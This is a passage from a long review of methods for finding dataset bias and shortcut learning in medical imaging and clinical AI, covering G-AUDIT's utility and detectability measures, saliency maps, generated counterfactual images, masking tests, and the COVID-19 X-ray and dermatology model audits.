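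Clinical trials add almost nothing on race. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found registered trials for only 34 of 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only three of those trials reported race or ethnicity in their subgroup analyses. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product whose public documents gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, although three had results for different makes of scanner. One of the three detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's.

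Even where the public record is thin, developers may have run the tests, and regulators may have seen more than was published. But a hospital choosing between products has only the public record and whatever the sellers agree to share.

### Models trained on undisclosed data

Some of the largest language models lack the documentation a reviewer needs to answer these questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. A reviewer can't find out who is in such data or whether it contains the cases in a published test. If it does, the model may be reproducing answers from its training. A company that adapts one of these models for hospitals may document the medical records it added very well and still have no information about the rest of the training data.

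Disclosure would only partly solve this, because collections of this size are hard to describe usefully. The Pile, an open collection of about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, has a datasheet that describes each source, including two collections of biomedical papers. But a list of sources doesn't show how often homeless patients appear alongside psychiatric diagnoses, a pattern that might explain why GPT-4o recommended so many mental health assessments for them. Finding that out requires searching the text itself. Alderman and colleagues didn't design their recommendations for such models, and expect that the recommendations may need updating.

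### From an unbalanced dataset to a biased model

Reviewers often treat a shortage of some group in the training data as a sign that the model will serve that group badly, and there is good evidence that a shortage can have this effect. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on image sets with different ratios of men to women. The models did consistently worse for the underrepresented sex once the imbalance was large enough. Alderman and colleagues likewise attribute a kidney-injury model's poor performance for women to a shortage of women in its training data.

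But a shortage doesn't always have this effect. It does the most harm when a disease looks different in the smaller group and the model has too few examples to learn the difference. If the disease looks the same in everyone, examples from the larger group help the model with both groups. When Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detects enlarged hearts, Black patients supplied 5% of the images and White patients 57%, yet the model missed disease less often in Black patients. If the training data had a similar mix, a reviewer going by the counts would have expected the model to miss disease more often in Black patients.

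A balanced dataset does not guarantee a fair model. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of each have a disease. Doctors diagnosed 90 of the sick men but only 70 of the sick women, and the records list everyone else as healthy. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will appear to have 100% sensitivity for both sexes, but its true sensitivity is 90% for men and 70% for women. The documentation could truthfully describe the dataset as balanced. A note that the labels came from doctors' diagnoses would give a careful reviewer some reason for doubt, but someone would have to re-examine the patients or find a better record of who was sick to measure the gap.

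## Measuring a dataset for shortcuts before training

The notes for ChestX-ray14 didn't mention chest drains. If its spreadsheet had included a column for them, anyone could have calculated how often drains appeared with collapsed lungs and checked whether software could spot a drain in the images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that makes both measurements for every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the type of camera. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

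### Utility and detectability

A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute carries information about the label and the model can find it in the input. G-AUDIT calls these properties utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a fraction p of patients are sick, then

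H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Uncertainty about the label is 1 bit when half the patients are sick and zero when all or none are. An attribute's utility is how much this uncertainty falls when someone learns the attribute.

Suppose an X-ray collection has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and a mark appears in the corner of 80% of the sick patients' images and 20% of the healthy patients'. Without the mark, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Among the marked images 80% are of sick patients, so the remaining uncertainty is

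−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The remaining uncertainty is the same among the unmarked images, 80% of which are of healthy patients. The mark's utility is therefore about 0.28 bits. A model that used only the mark would be right for 80% of these patients. At a hospital that didn't use the mark, it would classify every patient as healthy.

The mark is harmless if the developers crop the corners before training, so detectability matters. To measure it, the researchers split the dataset into several parts, train a model on all but one to predict the attribute from the images, and apply it to the part they left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, Â. Detectability is MI(A; Â). The researchers adjust their scores for chance and for the number of categories, so that a perfect match scores 1.

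There is a complication, which is that a model might guess the mark by recognizing the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, which introduced an earlier version of the method. They invented an attribute that was not in the images at all and assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions than to benign ones. Models still predicted it well above chance, because they could partly recognize malignancy. Data AUDIT deals with this by measuring detectability among patients with the same diagnosis:

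CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y).

By this measure, the invented attribute was undetectable.

G-AUDIT instead trains separate attribute predictors for sick and healthy patients, then pools their predictions. As described, this seems to be a weaker safeguard. If the developers had cropped out the corner mark, the predictor for sick patients could still predict "marked" every time, and the predictor for healthy patients could predict "unmarked". The pooled predictions would then carry 0.28 bits of information about the mark, even though the mark would no longer be in the images. But this leaked information can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it matters little when utility is low.

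G-AUDIT doesn't separate patients by label when the label is a consequence of the inputs, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. Separating them could create a link that doesn't otherwise exist. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease than those with injuries, even if injuries and disease are unrelated among all patients.

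### Tests with planted artifacts

The best evidence that these two measures predict bias comes from the Data AUDIT experiments. Pavlak and colleagues took 7,387 images from HAM10000, a public collection of skin lesion images, and added artifacts such as noise and image compression to malignant images more often than to benign ones. They then trained models to detect malignancy and tested them on a worst case in which every benign image had the artifact and no malignant image did. As the artifact's utility rose, the models' AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to harm performance more.

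The method correctly identified the artifact as visible in 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and bias level. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which had a negligible effect on the models.

G-AUDIT uses a similar experiment to convert an attribute's utility into a possible loss of accuracy. The researchers add an obvious mark to the data, vary how closely it follows the label, and train a model at each level. They then measure how much each model's AUC drops from test data with the same pattern to test data with the pattern reversed. The estimated worst-case loss for a real attribute is the drop caused by a mark with the same utility.

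### Skin images, clinical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing attributes. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
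| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have no medical bearing on cancer, but they can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. ICT&health gives the example of a clinic for high-risk patients and a general dermatology practice that used different cameras to photograph skin. A model trained on both sets of images could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. The researchers had resized and cropped all the ISIC images to the same dimensions before the audit, so traces of the original size, or of something associated with it, must have remained.

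A corner mark would have a utility of about 0.05 if it appeared on 63% of sick patients' images and 37% of healthy patients'. The estimated worst-case loss for the top attributes was about 0.2 AUC, enough to turn a good model into a poor one, even though a utility of 0.05 seems small. That loss would require the link between attribute and diagnosis to reverse completely, with the equipment once associated with cancer now used only for benign lesions. A new clinic is more likely to weaken or remove the link, which would do less harm.

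The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to judge whether doctors' wording stigmatized patients, for example by casting doubt on what they said or describing them as uncooperative. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for language about patients' compliance and about their appearance or demeanor. All three attributes had low utility for language about credibility.

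Race and sex may still matter here. All the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women, and about 95% of the pediatrics patients were Black. A model that relied on the specialty could therefore treat Black and White patients differently without using race directly. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out such disparities. Since G-AUDIT can rank race below a proxy for race, a reviewer should also check which patient groups the top-ranked attributes correlate with.

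The third test used 34,386 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement, such as temperature, was missing. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. The estimated worst-case loss for some attributes was again as high as 0.2 AUC.

The scores don't show whether an attribute is medically relevant or an accident of record-keeping. A patient on a ventilator is more likely to die, so a model should probably use that information, but a missing temperature may reflect only how a ward keeps its records. Drenkow and colleagues say that someone with medical expertise has to decide which attributes are relevant.

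### The zero for skin color

The score of 0.000 for skin color means that a patient's skin color gave essentially no information about whether the lesion was malignant. A model would therefore gain almost nothing by using skin color as a shortcut in this dataset, but the model could still be much worse at finding cancer on dark skin.

A dataset might contain 9,800 images of light skin and 200 of dark skin, with 20% of the lesions in each group malignant. Skin color would have zero utility because the malignancy rates are equal. But the model would have 1,960 training examples of cancer on light skin and only 40 on dark skin. If cancer looks different on dark skin, the model may miss most cancers in that group.

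The detectability score doesn't reveal this problem either. It shows that software could partly recover skin color from the images, much as other researchers have recovered patients' race from X-rays. It doesn't measure how accurate a diagnostic model would be for each group. Counting the malignant images by skin color would expose the shortage, and testing a trained model on each group separately could show whether the shortage had reduced its accuracy.

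Utility also tends to be low for attributes that affect few patients. Suppose 1% of patients come from a specialist clinic where 80% have the disease, compared with 20% everywhere else. The clinic's utility is only about 0.012 bits, less than a twentieth of the corner mark's. A model that detected the clinic might still classify nearly all of its patients as sick, including most of the 20% who are healthy.

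The result for skin color may not hold for other datasets. Pavlak and colleagues ranked the real attributes of HAM10000 by how much concern each raised, leaving out age, sex and location on the body because these are clinically relevant. The source of the images came first, skin type second, rulers third and ink marks fourth.

### What a flagged attribute means

G-AUDIT runs before anyone has trained a diagnostic model, so its output is a hypothesis about what such a model might do. Two models trained on the same images may rely on the camera to different degrees. Drenkow and colleagues trained models as a check and found that attributes G-AUDIT had scored as more detectable in the intensive-care data were generally easier to recover from a trained model's internal activity. This is encouraging, but a model can contain information that it doesn't use for its predictions. A more convincing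 test would run a model trained on the ISIC images at new clinics and measure how much of its error came from the flagged attributes.

All of these results come from the team that developed G-AUDIT, and no one else seems to have published results using it yet. Work on related tools gives some reason not to rely on a single detector. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods that look for shortcuts in a model's numerical summaries of images, and three of them raised false alarms on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but this rule would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods detected.

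Age is a particularly difficult attribute to interpret, because many diseases really are more common in older people. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), which examines models that read photographs of the retina, proposes a check for after training. It measures the correlation between the model's score ŷ and age a among patients without the disease:

ρ = Spearman(ŷ, a | y = 0).

The paper argues that if healthy patients' scores still rise with age, a real link between age and the disease can't explain the rise. This may be a little too strong, since an older patient's eye could show early changes that nobody has diagnosed yet. The check needs only the model's scores and the patients' ages and diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product.

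### Attributes that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 audit didn't cover rulers or ink marks, although both are known problems in skin images. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. Data AUDIT could include rulers and ink marks because it used extra metadata that another team had published.

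Software can now fill in some of the missing columns. *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such tool, MONET. MONET learned to match images with descriptions by training on 105,550 skin images paired with text from the medical literature. A user can name a concept, such as "ulcer", and MONET scores how well each image fits it.

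The researchers used MONET to audit more than 70,000 images from ISIC, the archive behind the 2019 dataset. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), they found that lesions photographed with orange stickers were mostly benign. Kim suggests this may be because dermatologists often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* reports that the links between concepts and malignancy differed between the archive's sources, so a model that learned a link from one clinic's images might fail on another's.

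With MONET, someone still has to think to look for stickers. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a method that generates the concepts itself. Given 29,967 ISIC images and no list of artifacts, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". Of the images it then flagged as containing an artifact, 95.5% did contain one, and it found 83.4% of all the images with artifacts.

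The researchers also tested how much harm this shortcut could do by inserting a colored patch into malignant images that a model had classified correctly. The model then got 74.9% of them wrong. Retraining it on filtered data reduced this to 59.9%, which is still very high.

These results are impressive, but they don't yet show that S²COPE can find an unknown shortcut. Researchers had already identified the colored patches as a problem, and the team used existing patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter out. S²COPE also depends on describing an artifact in words. Stickers and chest drains are easy to describe, but small differences between cameras are much harder, and G-AUDIT's top attributes in the skin images were probably proxies for those differences.

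*Interpretable and Automated Bias Detection for AI in Healthcare* (Alexiev, 2024) presents another automated method, which doesn't depend on people's assumptions about where bias lies. It found biases related to CT scanner type and patients' body mass index in the data used by a lung cancer model, with drops in AUC of around 10%.

Automated discovery and G-AUDIT could work well together, with discovery suggesting attributes for G-AUDIT to measure. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) recommends a similar process for auditing trained models, in which auditors examine the suggested attributes one at a time. If the dataset has no column for a suggested attribute, an expert could label a few images and let software label the rest, as *SpurCon* (2026) does for artifacts in medical images.

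The software's mistakes would make a shortcut look weaker than it is. If it mislabeled 10% of the images in the corner-mark example, the mark would appear to be on 74% of sick patients' images and 26% of healthy patients'. The mark's measured utility would fall from 0.28 to 0.17 bits, even though a model trained on the images could exploit it just as easily.

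## Explaining a trained model's predictions

A dataset audit can show that a model could learn a shortcut, but someone has to study a particular model's predictions to find out whether it did. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. Most of these methods change the input, or calculate the effect of changing it, and record how the output changes. They don't need the dataset to have a column for an attribute, so they can reveal shortcuts based on attributes that nobody thought to record.

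### Shapley values for tables

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular method for explaining models that use tables of patient data. It divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither of two features, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. The features together add 50 points, but A's contribution depends on whether it comes before or after B. The Shapley rule takes the average over both orders:

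| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A therefore gets 30 points and B gets 20. With n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. Twenty features have more than a million such sets, so the software usually estimates the answer from a sample. It also has to simulate missing features, typically by filling in values from other patients.

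The averages can hide differences between groups that a bias check is meant to find. In this example, B adds 10 points for patients without A and 30 points for patients with it. If A were membership of a minority group and B a diagnosis, the diagnosis would raise the predicted risk three times as much in that group. B's score of 20 averages the two effects, so it doesn't show the difference, although some SHAP software can report such interactions separately.

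### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. The simplest version measures how much the output f would change if a single pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter, which is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ. Software can calculate this for every pixel at once.

A gradient describes only tiny changes. If a hospital's mark has already pushed the predicted probability to 99.9%, making the mark slightly fainter may change almost nothing, even though removing it would change the diagnosis. A method called Expected Gradients deals with this by gradually blending a reference image x′ into the patient's image x. The credit for pixel i is the average of

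(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

over many reference images and stages of blending, with the gradient measured on the blended image. The credits add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the reference images.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. Many image models contain filters that respond to patterns such as edges or textures, and each filter records where its pattern appears on a small grid. Grad-CAM takes the grids Aₖ from the last layer of filters and combines them:

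map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to grid k, so filters that raise the score get larger weights. The grid may be only 7 squares by 7, which is enough to highlight a corner of an X-ray but not to outline a small letter in it.

Grad-CAM is very common in medical imaging. Of 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026), it revealed a problem in a skin-lesion model. As the researchers withheld patients' details, the Grad-CAM maps shifted from the lesion to background hair and a spot of surgical marker, and the model began to make mistakes. But the maps are far from precise. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph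 classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that the brightest point fell on the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists marking the same findings.

### Generated counterfactual images

A saliency map shows where in an image a model is sensitive to change, but not what kind of change matters. A counterfactual image is a patient's image altered so that the model gives a different answer. Comparing it with the original shows what the model responds to.

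Almost any image model will change its answer if someone adds the right pattern of faint noise, which would mean nothing to a doctor. Researchers therefore train a generator G to make realistic changes. Given an image x and a target prediction c, the generator should satisfy

f(G(x, c)) ≈ c and G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x.

The first condition makes the classifier give the target prediction. The second requires the generator to restore the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes. Another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator has to produce images that this network classifies as real.

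### The COVID-19 X-ray models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied what COVID-19 X-ray models relied on. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the Allen School. Lee spoke to UW News of hundreds of models, but the researchers trained their own models in the same way as the published ones, so their evidence about the published models is indirect.

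Their X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a collection of 408 images that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The X-rays of other patients came from ChestX-ray14, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The models did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish X-rays, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Those models also did poorly on the other dataset.

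The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop. The Spanish cases might have been harder, since a patient can test positive without visible signs of disease on an X-ray. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which had different styles in the two sources. They also highlighted arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19. These highlights probably reflected differences in how staff had positioned the patients.

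A generator trained to convert X-rays from one group to the other produced similar evidence. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Because the generator had learned from the images and not from the classifiers, its changes showed only what a model could use. The researchers then ran the converted images through their classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis.

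The most convincing evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the COVID-19 patient's odds as much, and only four raised the other patient's odds more. Moving one patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

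The test on outside X-rays had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations are also necessary because some shortcuts work at every hospital. If more men than women in the data have COVID-19, a model could gain accuracy by recognizing a patient's sex, and this would also raise its accuracy on an outside test with the same imbalance. The researchers showed that networks can recognize sex at a new hospital, but not that their COVID-19 models relied on it. They also didn't compare error rates between patient groups, so the study is much better evidence that explanations reveal shortcuts than that they reveal bias.

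### The dermatology audit

An audit of skin-cancer models came closer to finding bias between patient groups. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions such as moles. Two came from smartphone apps, and the researchers obtained them by unpacking the Android installation files. The other three were academic models or reproductions of them. Some other developers declined to share their models.

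All five models performed poorly on 282 images from Stanford clinics, the only test set known not to overlap with any model's training data. To find out what the models relied on, the researchers trained a generator for each model on each of two other image collections. From each original image, the generator made one version that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other so that they wouldn't mistake changes the generator made to every image for features the model used.

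Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which, chose the one that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They worked from 192 original images for each of the five models. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which nearly always moved the prediction toward melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. But the models also responded to features with doubtful medical relevance, including hair and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. DeGrave told the Allen School, in *More than skin deep* (2024), that the pinkness could come from lighting or color balance. The researchers tested the effect of color by changing the tint of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made one model more likely to predict a benign lesion and one of the apps more likely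 to predict melanoma, consistent with the generated images. The largest change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The finding most relevant to bias was that, in ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion consistently pushed predictions toward melanoma. It was the second most common difference in those photographs, and it was most prominent for a model whose training images showed only light skin. If the models respond to skin tone itself, people with darker skin may get more false alarms. But in the generated images, darker skin can't be distinguished from shadow or the effects of camera exposure, and in some of them the darker area was only a rim that made the lesion look larger. Confirming the bias would require comparing error rates by skin tone, which the audit didn't do.

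A dataset audit could easily have missed this. G-AUDIT found that skin color had zero utility in ISIC 2019, but a model trained without images of dark skin may still respond to such images in unexpected ways.

Explaining where a shortcut came from can also require the training data. Roxana Daneshjou, who co-wrote the audit, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a model might associate hair with melanoma because its training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin. Outsiders can't check this for the two apps because the developers haven't published how they trained them.

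### Other audits with generated images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how Google researchers used an image generator that changes one attribute at a time, and asked a panel that included clinicians and social scientists to interpret the results. One model estimated hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, from photographs of the eye. The model's estimates tended to be lower when eyeliner was thicker. Women wear more makeup than men and tend to have less hemoglobin, so eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex.

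Another model predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, and its predictions were associated with the position of the collarbones. Collarbones appear in different places depending on whether a patient is standing or in a hospital bed, and the researchers confirmed that the racial mix differed between these two types of X-ray in their data. Making sense of this result required knowing how hospitals take X-rays.

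*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested four chest X-ray models, including two large general-purpose ones. The researchers took X-rays with no reported abnormality, used a generator to add one disease, and found that all four models' predictions changed for diseases they hadn't tried to add. They concluded that the models probably treat one disease as a sign of others.

The generator may account for some of this. Radiologists judged 93% of its images realistic, but many showed an enlarged heart that the researchers had not asked for, including 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that predicts an enlarged heart for one of those images may well be correct.

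### Hiding the diseased region

In a masking test, which doesn't need a generator, the tester covers the part of the image that doctors would use for the diagnosis and checks whether the model can still make it. If nothing relevant remains visible, the AUC should fall to about 0.5.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied how well models detect five conditions in chest X-rays when the lungs are hidden. They used 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and covered the lungs either along their outline or with a larger rectangle. Models trained and tested on images with the rectangle still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden identified only 2 of the 35 conditions that were present, one of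 them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

This shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis, but not that a model trained on complete X-rays uses it. The researchers therefore also tested such models on masked images. For all five conditions, the models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For three conditions, their AUC was near or below 0.5 with only the lungs visible.

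Shortcuts may not explain all of this. Fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask, the heart is outside the lungs, and a model may do badly on cutouts because it wasn't trained on any. But SHAP did identify at least one shortcut. The researchers applied it by covering patches of each X-ray in different combinations, and found that a model used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, to predict an enlarged heart.

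The team's glaucoma models had apparently learned to treat a larger optic disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not one. Doctors look for glaucoma in the disc, which is where the nerve leaves the eye. The models seemed to pass the masking test because the AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden and 0.78 with only the disc visible. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0.

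Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could produce bias between patient groups. The basic masking test couldn't reveal the shortcut because the model was using the correct part of the image. However, this model was trained on cutouts, which make disc size unusually easy to detect, so a model trained on complete images might rely on it less.

Similar tests are useful for models that answer written questions about images, since a model can sometimes get the answer from the question alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, two of which received no images. The study replaced X-rays with ones for which the opposite answer was correct. Four systems clearly used the image, but even they repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap, when those answers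 were wrong. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, regardless of the image.

More capable models can have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models describe medical images they were never given. *NeuroQA* (2026) reports that the models in that study kept 70–99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were missing. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Without it, models still generally scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which was arguably the best response.

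A model that makes little use of the image must base its answers on other information, which may include text about the patient's race or sex, as in the *Hearsay* experiments.

### What the successful audits had in common

In the COVID-19 and dermatology studies, poor results on outside images gave researchers reason to suspect the models before they looked for explanations. Both teams then confirmed their findings by editing images. Without the marker swaps, the saliency maps would have been much weaker evidence that the COVID-19 models relied on side markers.

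The audits also depended on people who could interpret the results. Dermatologists could tell that hair has little to do with melanoma, and someone on Google's panel had to connect eyeliner with sex. Such experts are expensive, and limited access to models is another obstacle. A hospital can run a masking test or SHAP using only a product's outputs, but it needs the model itself to produce gradient maps or the kind of generated images used in the dermatology audit.

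Most importantly, reviewers could see the shortcuts. Side markers, pacemakers and eyeliner each occupy one area of an image and are easy to name, so highlighting that area may be enough to identify them. A pink tint covers the whole image, and finding it took generated images and many hours of dermatologists' time. Other shortcuts are even harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that X-rays with and without COVID-19 in one public dataset differed in sharpness and contrast. A model could exploit those differences without relying on any object that a saliency map could highlight.

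## Biases that post-hoc explanations miss

Sensible-looking explanations are often poor evidence that a model is sound. Researchers have built models with known faults, and models they knew were using patients' race, and found that popular explanation methods did not show the problem.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines in an image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, a map like that would highlight the lungs and heart whatever the model was doing.

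"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys everything the model learned, so its saliency maps should change completely. The second trains a new model on the same data with the labels shuffled. That model can only memorize its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

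Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Integrated Gradients, a close relative of the method in the COVID-19 audit, gave a mixed result. The signs in its map, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

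In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the first of these tests on eight methods, using chest X-rays. A method passed if randomizing the model changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Five methods failed for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed for both conditions, while plain gradients failed for collapsed lungs. The results for guided backpropagation and plain gradients reverse those from 2018.

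*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a likely reason: the outcome depends on the images and the task. In its modified tests, where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. A hospital therefore can't assume a method that works on photographs will work on its X-rays.

Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps pointed to the disease. As a baseline, they averaged the outlines of all the collapsed lungs in their training and validation images and used that one picture for every patient. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, located collapsed lungs significantly better than this baseline, and XRAI had failed the randomization test for both conditions. The maps also varied between models trained in the same way. For one method, the similarity between two such models' maps was only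 0.18, where 1 means identical.

### Shortcuts that reviewers aren't looking for

The COVID-19 researchers already suspected their models when they made saliency maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when a reviewer has no such suspicion. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, then trained a model to sort X-rays by age group. They counted the model as faulty if adding the tag to other patients' X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

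When the researchers gave a faulty model an X-ray with the tag, the maps highlighted the tag. But a reviewer at a hospital that doesn't use the tag would see only X-rays without it, and the maps for those gave no clear sign of a fault. The blurred background was hard to detect with these methods even when the researchers knew about it.

The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. So a highlighted hospital mark is weak evidence on its own that a model uses it.

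The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
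|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about faulty models, but a rating of 3 is neutral, and a neutral reviewer might well approve the model. Showing people the training images that most influenced a prediction made them as doubtful about sound models as about faulty ones. Only people who had received the warning and used the concept test clearly rejected the faulty model. That test measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, so it depends on the user choosing the right one. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with pictures of dogs, though the study can't show this.

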